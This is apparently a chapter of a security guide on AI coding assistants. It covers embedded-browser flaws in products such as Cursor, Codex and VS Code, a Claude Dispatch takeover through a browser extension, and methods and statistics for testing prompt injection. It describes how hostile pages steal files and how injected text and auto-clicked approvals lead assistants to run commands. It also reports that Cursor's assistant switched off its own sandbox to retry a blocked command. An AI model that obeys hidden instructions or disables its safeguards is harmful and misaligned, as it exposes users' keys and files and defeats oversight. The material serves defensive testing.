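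Local files need a similar rule. text/plain's *Restrictions on File Urls* (2019) explains that Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome and Edge are built on, treats every file: address as a separate origin, so a page opened from the disk cannot read the file next to it. As a result, an XML document whose stylesheet is in another local file usually appears blank. Chrome and Edge have a start-up option that relaxes the rule, and a developer who wants previews of local projects to work has a reason to relax it too.

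Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents on users' computers, studied what happens when developers do so. It published the results on 29 October 2026 under the name EMBRACE, for an embedded browser trusted like a real one. The study covered five programs for developers: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. According to Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, each vendor had loosened its browser so that the assistant could preview a project or read an open tab. The researchers tested whether three rules of ordinary browsers still held:

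- A page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

Every product broke one of them. The dates in the table come from KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) and Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026).

| Product | What a page could do | Reported to the vendor | Status on 29 October 2026 |
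|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Get a command run after one key press | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Fixed before any report | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
| Codex | Read any of the user's files | 27 July | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read any of the user's files | 10 September | Not fixed, report declined |
| Claude Desktop | Read any of the user's files | 23 July | Unclear |

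#### File theft in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop

The attack on these three products begins with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set up the project by following the instructions file in it. The assistant then offers a link to an HTML page in the project. When the developer clicks the link, a script in the page reads files from the disk and sends them to the attacker without any visible sign.

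The assistant only offers a link that the project's instructions call for, though KIberblick points out that the developer's trust in the assistant then carries over to the link. A developer could also open the same page without an assistant. Microsoft's *Integrated browser* describes opening local HTML pages and saved web archives as a normal VS Code feature, available from the file list or a toolbar button.

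Under Chromium's rule, the page could not have read any other file. Codex did not limit which files a page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the project folder, which is looser than Chromium's rule but would still have protected the rest of the disk if the restriction had covered every script a page can start. They checked only the page itself, so a web worker, a script that the page runs in the background, could read any file. A check at the point where the browser opens files would have covered both the page and the worker.

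A script needs a file's path to read it. The researchers found paths by reading the hidden index files that macOS leaves in every folder a user has opened in Finder. Each index listed the folder's contents, so the script could work through the disk one folder at a time. On the test machine it collected SSH keys, which log a developer in to servers, along with access tokens and files of stored passwords. Only macOS creates these indexes, but developers' keys are usually in standard places on other systems too, so an attacker could guess the path.

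*Escaping misconfigured VSCode extensions* (2023), a post by a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, describes earlier, related flaws in two of Microsoft's own VS Code extensions that let an attacker escape the editor's web panels and steal local files. One of the extensions displayed reports from code-checking tools, and a crafted report could insert a script into the panel. The post treats the panel's isolation as a second line of defence and advises developers not to run untrusted scripts there at all. A web preview can't follow that advice, because its purpose is to run whatever the page contains, so it has to rely mainly on isolation for protection.

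#### Commands in Cursor

In Cursor, the attack came from a web page. The embedded browser gave every page a function for placing content in the composer, the box where the developer writes to the assistant. The researchers' page showed a button labelled "Start setup" with a command hidden behind it. The assistant read the command and proposed to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the assistant then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The command installed a package whose setup script opened the Calculator program. An attacker could have started any program with the developer's permissions.

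This attack depends partly on the model, and the researchers say it doesn't succeed with every one. The browser has a separate fault, because no web page should have a function for writing in the composer. Removing that function stops this route whichever model the user has chosen.

#### A false address in Copilot

Copilot's preview let the page report its own address. The program checked that the reported text looked like a web address but did not compare it with the page it had loaded. An attacker could therefore show a fake login form under GitHub's address. Copilot passed the same false address to the assistant, so asking the assistant whether the site was genuine would not have helped. The flaw was present in version 1.1.27 on 26 September. It gave no access to files or commands, and the victim still had to type a password.

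#### How far to rely on the study, and how to repeat its tests

KIberblick notes that the report also serves as advertising for Forever Security's products, but the vendors' responses support the report's findings. Cursor and GitHub changed their programs, and OpenAI told the news site The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a fix.

This pattern also appears outside coding tools. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several browsers with built-in assistants, including some that leak data from one site to another. It attributes the attacks to inadequate isolation and compares the resulting vulnerabilities to flaws that web developers spent decades learning to prevent.

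To test file access, a reviewer can put a file containing a unique phrase outside the project folder and open a local page that tries to read it. The page should try from its own script and from everywhere else it can run one, including frames, new windows and background workers. If any attempt succeeds, the check fails. The reviewer should repeat the test with a page of each file type the browser opens. In VS Code, these are .html, .htm, .mhtml and .mht.

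To check which commands a web page can run, the reviewer can list the functions that the embedded browser offers to a page's scripts and compare them with a standard browser's. Any website can use the extra functions as entry points. To check the address bar, the reviewer can load a test page that reports a false address and see whether the user or the assistant receives that address.

### The dispute over folder trust

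Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever Security's reports on file theft, citing Workspace Trust, a feature VS Code introduced in June 2021, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code's 'Workspace Trust' Can Restrict Automatic Code Execution* (2021). When a user opens a folder, VS Code asks whether they trust the people who wrote its files. Until the user agrees, VS Code stays in Restricted Mode, which restricts features that could run the project's code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that this mode blocks the terminal, for example, because a command shell may automatically run scripts it finds in the folder.

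The vendors' answer is partly convincing. Once a user has trusted a folder, its build scripts can run with that user's permissions, so a hostile script could read the SSH keys without using the browser. On that view, a malicious page gains no access that a malicious project would not already have.

Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied to Zorz that an AI coding tool is useless in a project the user has not trusted, so everyone agrees to the prompt, and in practice it "provides zero protection to the user". Figures on how often people decline would help to settle whether users behave this way, but his claim is plausible because the dialog appears before the user can look at the project with the tool's help.

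The stronger argument against the vendors is that VS Code and Claude Desktop confine a local page to the project folder. That limit would have no purpose if trusting a folder meant trusting its pages with the whole disk, so a worker that gets around it is a bug by the vendors' own standard. Anthropic also seems to have changed its mind quickly or judged two similar reports differently. It declined the report Forever Security filed on 23 July and accepted an equivalent one Noma Security filed the next day.

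A folder also stays trusted after its files change. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises people to review certain configuration files before trusting a repository, "including changes made by others". A project that was harmless when a developer trusted it can gain a hostile page in a later update. A reviewer should therefore run the file tests in a trusted folder, since that is how people will use the program, and should not treat the trust prompt as a substitute for isolation.

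#### Fixes since October

KIberblick found no matching fix in the release notes for VS Code 1.144.0 (28 October) or Codex 0.166.0 (29 October). Neither the researchers nor Anthropic had said whether a fix existed for Claude Desktop or which version contained it. The release highlights in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.146* (11 November) and *Visual Studio Code 1.149* (2 December) do not mention a fix either.

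That isn't conclusive, because highlights mostly cover new features and vendors sometimes fix flaws quietly. Cursor's fix, for example, came with no advisory or version number. The only reliable check is to run the file test on the installed version. Until a program passes, its users can open local pages in an ordinary browser, as KIberblick recommends. VS Code 1.149 also adds a built-in PDF preview, which needs its own review because people may use it to open files from strangers.

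### Services that listen only on the user's computer

Many programs run a small server on the user's machine so that their parts can communicate. An editor might use one to connect its main window to a preview panel or an add-on. The server listens on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost. Other computers cannot reach this address, so developers often conclude that the server needs no password.

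The conclusion is wrong because the user's browser is on the same computer. When a script in a web page sends a request to 127.0.0.1, the request never leaves the computer. It looks to the server like any other local connection, even though a stranger wrote the script.

The same-origin policy normally prevents the script from reading the server's reply, but browsers still send many simple requests to other origins. A request to open a project or start a task may therefore take effect even though the browser withholds the reply. Web developers call this cross-site request forgery.

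The policy also has gaps that matter for local servers:

- It does not cover WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that many developer tools use. The server has to check for itself which website opened the connection.
- It identifies a website by name. An attacker who controls a domain can change its address to 127.0.0.1 after the page has loaded. The browser may then treat the local server as part of the attacker's site and let the script read its replies. This is called DNS rebinding.

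Recent versions of Chrome ask the user before a public website connects to a local address. A server's developer should not rely on this prompt, because they can't control which browser the user has or how the user answers.

With the right permissions, a browser extension can run scripts inside other websites and read replies that the policy would hide from an ordinary page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers used a single extension to take over AI features in five products built on Chromium. Some of the demonstrations reached files and sensors.

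A local server should require proof that a request comes from the program's own components. The program can create a random secret each time it starts, give it only to those components, and refuse any request without it. The server should also use the information browsers include in requests to check which site sent the request, which exposes a hostile page, and which host name it was meant for, which exposes DNS rebinding. Where possible, developers can avoid the problem by using a named pipe or a Unix socket, which are channels inside the operating system that web pages cannot open.

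The reviewer uses the operating system to list every port on which the program is listening, then opens a page from an unrelated website and has it send each port a harmless request, such as one that would change the colour theme. The reviewer then tries again from a separate local program, with the secret missing and with a wrong host name. If the setting changes in any of these trials, unauthorized requests may be able to trigger the server's other functions too.

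### Claude Dispatch: when the web session is the attacker's tool

A secret shared between local components does not protect a program that also accepts instructions from a website. Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can work with files and run commands. On 4 November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that the feature also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The site showed no link to the feature, but a script on the page could still reach it.

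The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes two main preconditions for an attack. The victim's browser needed an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai, and the victim had to be signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop with Dispatch turned on. The computer also had to be awake with the desktop program open. An attacker could use a malicious extension or take over a legitimate one through a bad update or a security flaw.

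In the test, a script opened Dispatch and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude held back at first because it did not recognise the package, but went ahead after a follow-up message that seemed to come from the user. The approval requests appeared in the same web page, so the script clicked "Allow" whenever the button was there. The package's setup script then opened Calculator.

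Unlike text in a prompt injection, the hostile text arrived through the user's own channel, in the user's name. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's requests from the contents of documents would have had no sure way to tell that these requests were false. The missing check was in the connection. Dispatch correctly verified that the session belonged to the user's account, but Weizman argues that a signed-in web session is not evidence that the user authorised a command on their machine.

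The researchers ran the browser and Claude Desktop on one computer. Since Dispatch connects devices, they say the same attack could go from a browser at home to a work laptop signed in to the same personal account, but they did not demonstrate this. They had seen personal accounts being used on their customers' work computers with cross-device Dispatch turned on. They report no real attacks.

Forever Security told Anthropic about the flaw on 14 May. Forever Security says Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May and closed it as a duplicate of something Anthropic's own staff had found. On 13 October Anthropic said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The researchers say the flaw still worked in early November. The Hacker News found that the help page didn't mention a retirement, but listed Dispatch as closed to new users, with some existing subscribers able to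 continue "for now".

Retiring Dispatch would close this route. Weizman says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they also let the web direct an agent on the computer. He reports no test of either, so this claim is weaker than the one about Dispatch. A reviewer can apply the same test to any product of this kind by signing in to the website on a test account, letting a script operate the page, and asking for a harmless action on the desktop, such as creating an empty file. If the file appears without anyone touching the desktop, anyone who controls the website can also control the computer.

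A safer design would ask for confirmation in the desktop program itself, where the extension cannot click. The program could also accept remote tasks only from devices the user has paired with the computer, each with a key stored outside the browser. A script on the website would then have neither the key nor access to the confirmation button.

### Review checklist

- Allowed link types: the program passes only a short list of schemes to the operating system. It checks the final form of each address, and it applies the same rule to links in documents, previews and the assistant's replies.
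- Page isolation: a page in the embedded browser cannot read local files beyond those the preview needs, whether it tries directly or through a frame, a new window or a background worker. It has no functions that an ordinary browser would withhold, and it cannot set the address shown to the user or the assistant.
- Authentication of local requests: every local server demands a secret that web pages cannot obtain, and it rejects requests from unknown sites or with unexpected host names.
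- Separation of web sessions from commands: signing in to a website is not enough to run anything on the computer. The user confirms the action on the computer itself or sends it from a paired device.

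## Testing whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in content

A language model picks its words partly at random, so unlike a link filter, it can respond differently to the same input. It may ignore a hidden instruction nine times and follow it on the tenth, and a small change in wording may affect how often it follows the instruction. Testing an assistant for prompt injection therefore means estimating an attack success rate, which also depends heavily on who is attacking.

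### How an indirect injection works

A system card is a document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker hides the instruction in an email and sends it to the victim.
2. The victim asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. The program fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input, next to the developer's instructions and the victim's request.
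3. The model treats the hidden text as a request and produces a tool call that forwards the messages.
4. The program carries out the tool call, which looks just like one the victim wanted.

The victim does nothing unusual, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that also began with an email. The attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim. If a thousand people's assistants read the email and the attack works on 1% of them, about ten people lose their messages.

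Developers can rarely stop a stranger from sending text. But they can strip or scan the text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore instructions in documents, and make the program check a tool call before acting on it. A test should record which of these defenses stopped each attack. If only the model's refusal stopped an attack, the protection may disappear when the developer switches models.

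### Where the text can sit

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the company's automated attacker, whose hostile text may appear in part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. An editor or spreadsheet that has gone online has more places than these where such text could appear.

| Place | Why the user may not notice the text |
|---|---|
| Document text | It is tiny, matches the page colour or sits on page 40 |
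| Comments, notes and tracked changes | The current view hides them |
| Metadata, such as the title, author and image descriptions | It appears only in a properties panel |
| Hidden rows and sheets in a spreadsheet | The sender hid them before sharing the file |
| Code comments and a project's instruction files | Developers seldom read every file in a project |
| File and folder names | The program may give the assistant a list that the user never opens |
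| Calendar entries and emails | Strangers can send them, and the assistant reads many at once |
| Retrieved web pages and previews | The program fetches them in the background |
| Results and error messages from tools | The program may show only the assistant's summary |
| Images | A model that reads images can pick up lettering the user overlooks |
| Saved conversations | Text from last week's file may still be in the history |

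The quickest way to find out which of these apply is to log the full input that the program sends to the model for each kind of task. If comments never reach the model, nobody can attack through them. If the author field reaches the model during a summary, the developer can probably leave that field out.

Text pasted into the user's message needs a separate test because it arrives as part of the request, whereas a program can label a tool's output as coming from outside. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from the previous model that developers may need to handle. An editor that copies the selected passage into the user's message creates this problem for every document.

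### A test procedure

The tester first defines the attacker's goal. A goal such as "the assistant misbehaves" is too vague, because two testers would count different things. OpenAI gives each test environment a threat model that specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The Hacker News (2026) lists some goals from OpenAI's sample attacks, including fraudulent payment instructions, uploading a file of credentials and turning off two-factor authentication.

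Each goal needs its own check. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers the range of things an attacker might want, which can be as minor as a reply in the wrong language. For the invented editor, harmless stand-ins could look like this:

| Attacker's goal | What the tester sets up | Evidence of success |
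|---|---|---|
| Mislead the reader | A contract with a penalty clause | The summary omits the clause more often than it does for a clean copy |
| Send private text out | A unique phrase in the open document | The phrase arrives at the tester's own server |
| Damage other files | A dummy file beside the document | The dummy file has changed |
| Run a command | A spare machine with logging | The log shows a command that the task did not need |

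All four checks are based on what the program did or produced. The assistant's own account is weaker evidence, since a model may describe an action it never took or omit one it did take. Anthropic's browser tests use a program inside the test environment to check whether each injection succeeded. The comparison with a clean copy matters most for misleading text, because a model may drop the clause from a summary even without an attack.

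The tester then writes several versions of the instruction for each goal and places them in every location that reaches the model. Some versions should look like commands and others like ordinary document content. The tester should also confirm from the log that the model received the text, because a score of zero may only mean that the program cut the document off before the hostile line. Anthropic selects its browser environments so that the model is always exposed to the attack.

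Four goals, eight carriers and five wordings make 160 cases, and ten attempts at each make 1,600 runs. When n independent trials produce no successes, a common rule of thumb is that the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3/n. If all 1,600 runs fail, using them as n would give a limit of 0.19%, but ten attempts at the same case resemble each other, so the tester should use the 160 cases instead. The limit is then about 1.9% for the share of similar cases that would succeed within ten attempts. This is probably still too low, because many of the cases share a carrier or a wording and so are not fully independent.

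The calculation covers only attacks like those in the set. A real attacker who fails will try something else, so the tester needs a second round in which a person or a model sees what the assistant did and rewrites the attack. Before this round, the tester should decide how many attempts the attacker gets, whether they can see tool calls, and whether they know which defences are on.

The test should also check that the assistant can still do ordinary work, since, as OpenAI notes, a model that does less is harder to attack. In training, OpenAI rewards its defending models for resisting the attack while still finishing the original task. The editor's tester can run the same summaries and edits on clean files, and add some files that contain legitimate instructions, such as a recipe, a software manual or an article about prompt injection. If the assistant refuses to summarise the manual, users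 will look for a way to turn the protection off.

Finally, the tester should record the settings that were actually in force. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic and others, found that some of its published runs "without thinking" (without the model writing out its reasoning before it answers) had used thinking because a default had changed. The tester should also record which model answered each request, since it is not always the one the user selected.

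### Reading a success rate: Claude Opus 4.6

One average can obscure large differences in attack success rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, gave results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reported the figures for attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface with thinking on. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

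If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently had a 0.178 probability of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. After 200, the chance that every attempt had failed would be about 1 in 10¹⁷, so success would be practically certain. The measured rate is far lower, so the attempts were not independent with the same chance of success. Some scenarios were much harder to break than others, and an attacker who failed in a hard one mostly kept failing.

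The percentages suggest how many scenarios there were. Anthropic's later cards use 14 for this setting, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14, while 57.1% is 8 out of 14. The attacker therefore probably broke 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them, and never broke the other three. That still leaves open how the successes were spread among the 11. Here are two invented patterns that both fit the published figures:

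| Pattern across 14 scenarios | One attempt | Within 10 | Within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven fall 22.7% of the time, three never | 17.8% | 73% | 78.6% |
| Two always fall, nine fall 5.5% of the time, three never | 17.8% | 42% | 78.6% |

A developer facing the second pattern could cut the average to 3.5% by fixing the two worst scenarios, but a patient attacker would still get through in nine of the 14. A developer facing the first pattern has no such quick fix. Testers should therefore publish the rate for each scenario, or at least the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, alongside the average.

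Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% within ten attempts, close to the reported figure, and 99% within 100, well above it.

The success rate for a single attempt predicts how many people will be harmed by a hostile email sent to thousands, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is a better guide when an attacker wants one company's files and can send a new document every day. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without safeguards, so its figures for operating a computer would have been a poor forecast for a coding tool.

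### Results for recent models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) shows results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. A product team that moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 should repeat its own tests rather than assume every case has improved.

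Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card covers prompt injection in section 5.2, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone approving the model should use the rates in that section, because its predecessor's may not carry over.

The predecessor's card is still worth studying for its method, because it compares Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in several settings and states the attempts and safeguards. All results below are with thinking on. "Probes" are classifiers that scan content for injected instructions, and "auto mode" adds a second classifier that can block tool calls.

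| Setting and attempts | Injection safeguards | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, 37 scenarios, chance of success within 15 attempts | None | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Coding, original attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 9.26%, 31 scenarios |
| Same | Probes | 0.39%, 11 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None | 90.93%, 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios |
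| Same | Probes | 18.21%, 40 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | None | 0.18%, 1 scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Same | Probes | 0.18%, 1 scenario | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing, 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | None | 2.09%, 7 scenarios | 2.64%, 10 scenarios |
| Same | Auto mode | 0% | 0% |

Figures in this table can be compared within a row but not across rows. The coding attackers had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while the browsing attacks came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so the better results for browsing don't show that it is safer than coding.

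Even tests with the same name can differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports that the fixed attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and started testing the model with Anthropic's misuse classifiers switched on.

#### An older model behind the new one

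When one of those misuse classifiers flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, Anthropic's system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, it answered about 64%, including every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

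That zero is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the classifier decides which requests reach the newer model, Fable 5.1, which may have received the milder attacks. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can also send a user's work to a model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection, and a test of the newer model alone would miss this risk.

Fixed attacks succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, in 0.06% and 0.07% of runs respectively. The older model's weakness became clear only when an attacker trained on the scenarios.

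#### What a zero is worth

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of the browsing test's 110 scenarios. By the rule of thumb above, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios. The attackers had also prepared their attacks against Opus 4.7 and had not practised on auto mode. After a July test likewise found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which goes further than this evidence. The results do support the narrower conclusion that auto mode stops attacks that succeeded against earlier models.

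#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's document on GPT-Red covers the company's models up to GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. On several of OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 97% of the time. These results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 would perform, so it needs its own test.

Developers also use different measures. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score (higher is better) for known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic reports attack success (lower is better). Inverting one scale would not make the results comparable, because the attacks and settings also differ.

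*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests assistants on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most published attacks but is not immune. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, though it checks outcomes with fixed rules instead of using an AI model to judge them.

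### Training the model against attacks

The most direct defence is to train a model on many injections and reward it for ignoring them. People cannot write enough varied attacks, so laboratories train other models to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker for the company's browser assistant, and GPT-Red is a more general successor.

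GPT-Red learns by playing against a group of defending models. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

OpenAI rebuilt the test environments of a public competition and had people and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and people found one in 13%. GPT-Red also discovered a new kind of attack, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

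OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which reach the model in the conversation itself rather than through a file or web page. The test environments were not part of the training, which rules out simple memorisation of the scenarios. But GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, so the result does not show how it would cope with a different attacker.

In results Anthropic published in July, Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate for GPT-5.5 was almost the same, at 20.8%, although OpenAI reports a sixfold drop in failures between roughly those two generations on its hardest test of direct injections. Progress on OpenAI's direct injections seems to have carried over only weakly to Gray Swan's indirect ones.

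Training can also make a model refuse useful work. OpenAI checked for this and found that ordinary abilities were unaffected. This is good evidence about the model in general, but only a test on an editor's own tasks can show whether the model still follows harmless instructions in a user's style guide.

### Scanning what goes in and what comes out

A developer who cannot retrain the model can put a classifier in front of it, as Anthropic does with its probes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes similar measures at Microsoft, which scans inputs with Prompt Shields. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text to set it apart from the rest of the input. Like other markers, this does not guarantee that the model will keep the two separate.

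In the September results, probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. Probes are worth having, though they help much less if nobody is there to notice repeated attempts and block the sender.

Anthropic argues that an attack on auto mode has to defeat the probes and the tool-call classifier independently, because the probes act on incoming content and the classifier acts on outgoing requests. An attack does meet the two layers one after the other, but its chances of getting past each may still be linked.

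The probes' results suggest such a link between the probes and the model. On Opus 5, the probes let through about a fifth of the attacks that had worked before. If they had done the same on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, its attack success rate would have fallen from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. This is likely because the attacks subtle enough to work on Sonnet 5 also get past the probes. A reviewer should therefore measure the layers together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

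Tests also need to measure false alarms. Suppose a company's staff open 100,000 documents a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand. That would interrupt 100 tasks a day, perhaps with no real attack among them, and staff will soon learn to dismiss the warning.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which both of Anthropic's cards cite, is about attackers who study a defence after its developer publishes it. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences against injections and related attacks. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

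In Anthropic's September card, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 coding scenarios after Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Anyone who had approved a coding tool based on the lower figure would have been relying mainly on a measure of the earlier attacker's skill. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports a 0.00% success rate in a commissioned test of a coding agent, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. A targeted attack later reached roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample.

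Anthropic replies that such tests deliberately favour the attacker. The trained attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The company calls the stronger test a useful stress test and does not treat its rates as a forecast.

This is a fair point about a private system inside one company, but it is much weaker for an editor that anyone can install. The attacker can buy a copy, practise on their own machine for as long as they like, and send the victim only the version that works, so the victim's employer would see one attempt.

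OpenAI has demonstrated this approach on a vending machine run by an AI agent in its office. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-Red had better information than most outsiders would, but the buyer of an editor could build a similar test bench.

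A reviewer of such an editor should therefore let the adaptive attacker practise on the finished product with its classifiers on, then count how often the best attacks work on a fresh installation. Anthropic's card describes an attacker that trained on the scenarios but does not mention training against the probes, so the 18.21% for Opus 5 may be lower than a fully prepared attacker would achieve.

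Repeating the adaptive round after each change of model or classifier will show whether attacks are succeeding less often. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so the program also needs to limit what the assistant can do after a successful injection. If an injection still succeeds once in 200 attempts in a scenario where the assistant's tool can delete files, the developer should restrict that tool before rewording the model's instructions again.

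## Limiting what the assistant can run, and when it must ask

A developer can limit the effects of a successful injection by adding checks to the program that receives the assistant's tool calls. The program applies these checks before it runs a command, starts a script or changes a file.

### How a tool call leads to code execution

Sometimes the model generates a harmful command and the program runs it. If a text editor's assistant has a tool that runs any command, an instruction hidden in text it reads can cause it to delete a folder, even if the software has no bugs. The developer's mistake was to offer such a broad tool, or to run its commands without checking them.

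In other cases the call looks like ordinary data and the program turns it into code. Microsoft (2026) described an example in May from Semantic Kernel, its framework for building assistants. The company's researchers built a hotel finder in which the model supplied the name of a city. Semantic Kernel inserted that name into a line of Python and ran the line to filter the hotels. A hidden instruction could make the model supply code instead of a city. The developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of dangerous Python names, but the researchers found code that the list did not cover. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw (CVE-2026-26030), mainly by allowing filters to use only a few listed kinds of expression and function.

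An allowed action can also change what runs later. In Semantic Kernel for .NET before version 1.71.0, a developer had accidentally let the model call a function that copied files from a cloud sandbox to any destination on the user's computer (CVE-2026-25592). An attacker could use this function to save a script where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. A check on commands would have missed this, because the tool call only saved a file. Microsoft stopped the model from calling the function and added a check on destinations for developers who call it themselves.

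Code editors have many files of this kind, such as build scripts and task settings. In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got hostile content into configuration files in all nine pairings of assistant and editor they tested.

### Listing tools by effect

A reviewer can sort tools by four effects: read, write, send and run. Each tool's label should reflect the worst effect its arguments allow, which may differ from what its name suggests. The table applies these labels to some tools that the invented editor's assistant might have.

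| Tool | Apparent effect | Worst effect | Rule once the assistant has read outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the open document | Read | Read | Allow |
| Open any file | Read | Read, including saved keys | Only files the user has picked |
| Replace the selected passage | Write | Write | Allow, with undo |
| Save a file anywhere | Write | Run, if another program later starts the file | Only document types, in the document's folder |
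| Request a web address | Read | Send, because the address can carry text | Only listed sites |
| Run a script | Run | Run | Remove the tool |

To fill in the last column, the reviewer finds each place where outside text enters the model's input and assumes that the attacker chooses every later tool call. This assumption applies as long as the text stays in the conversation, and also in a new conversation if the assistant reads back a note it saved based on that text.

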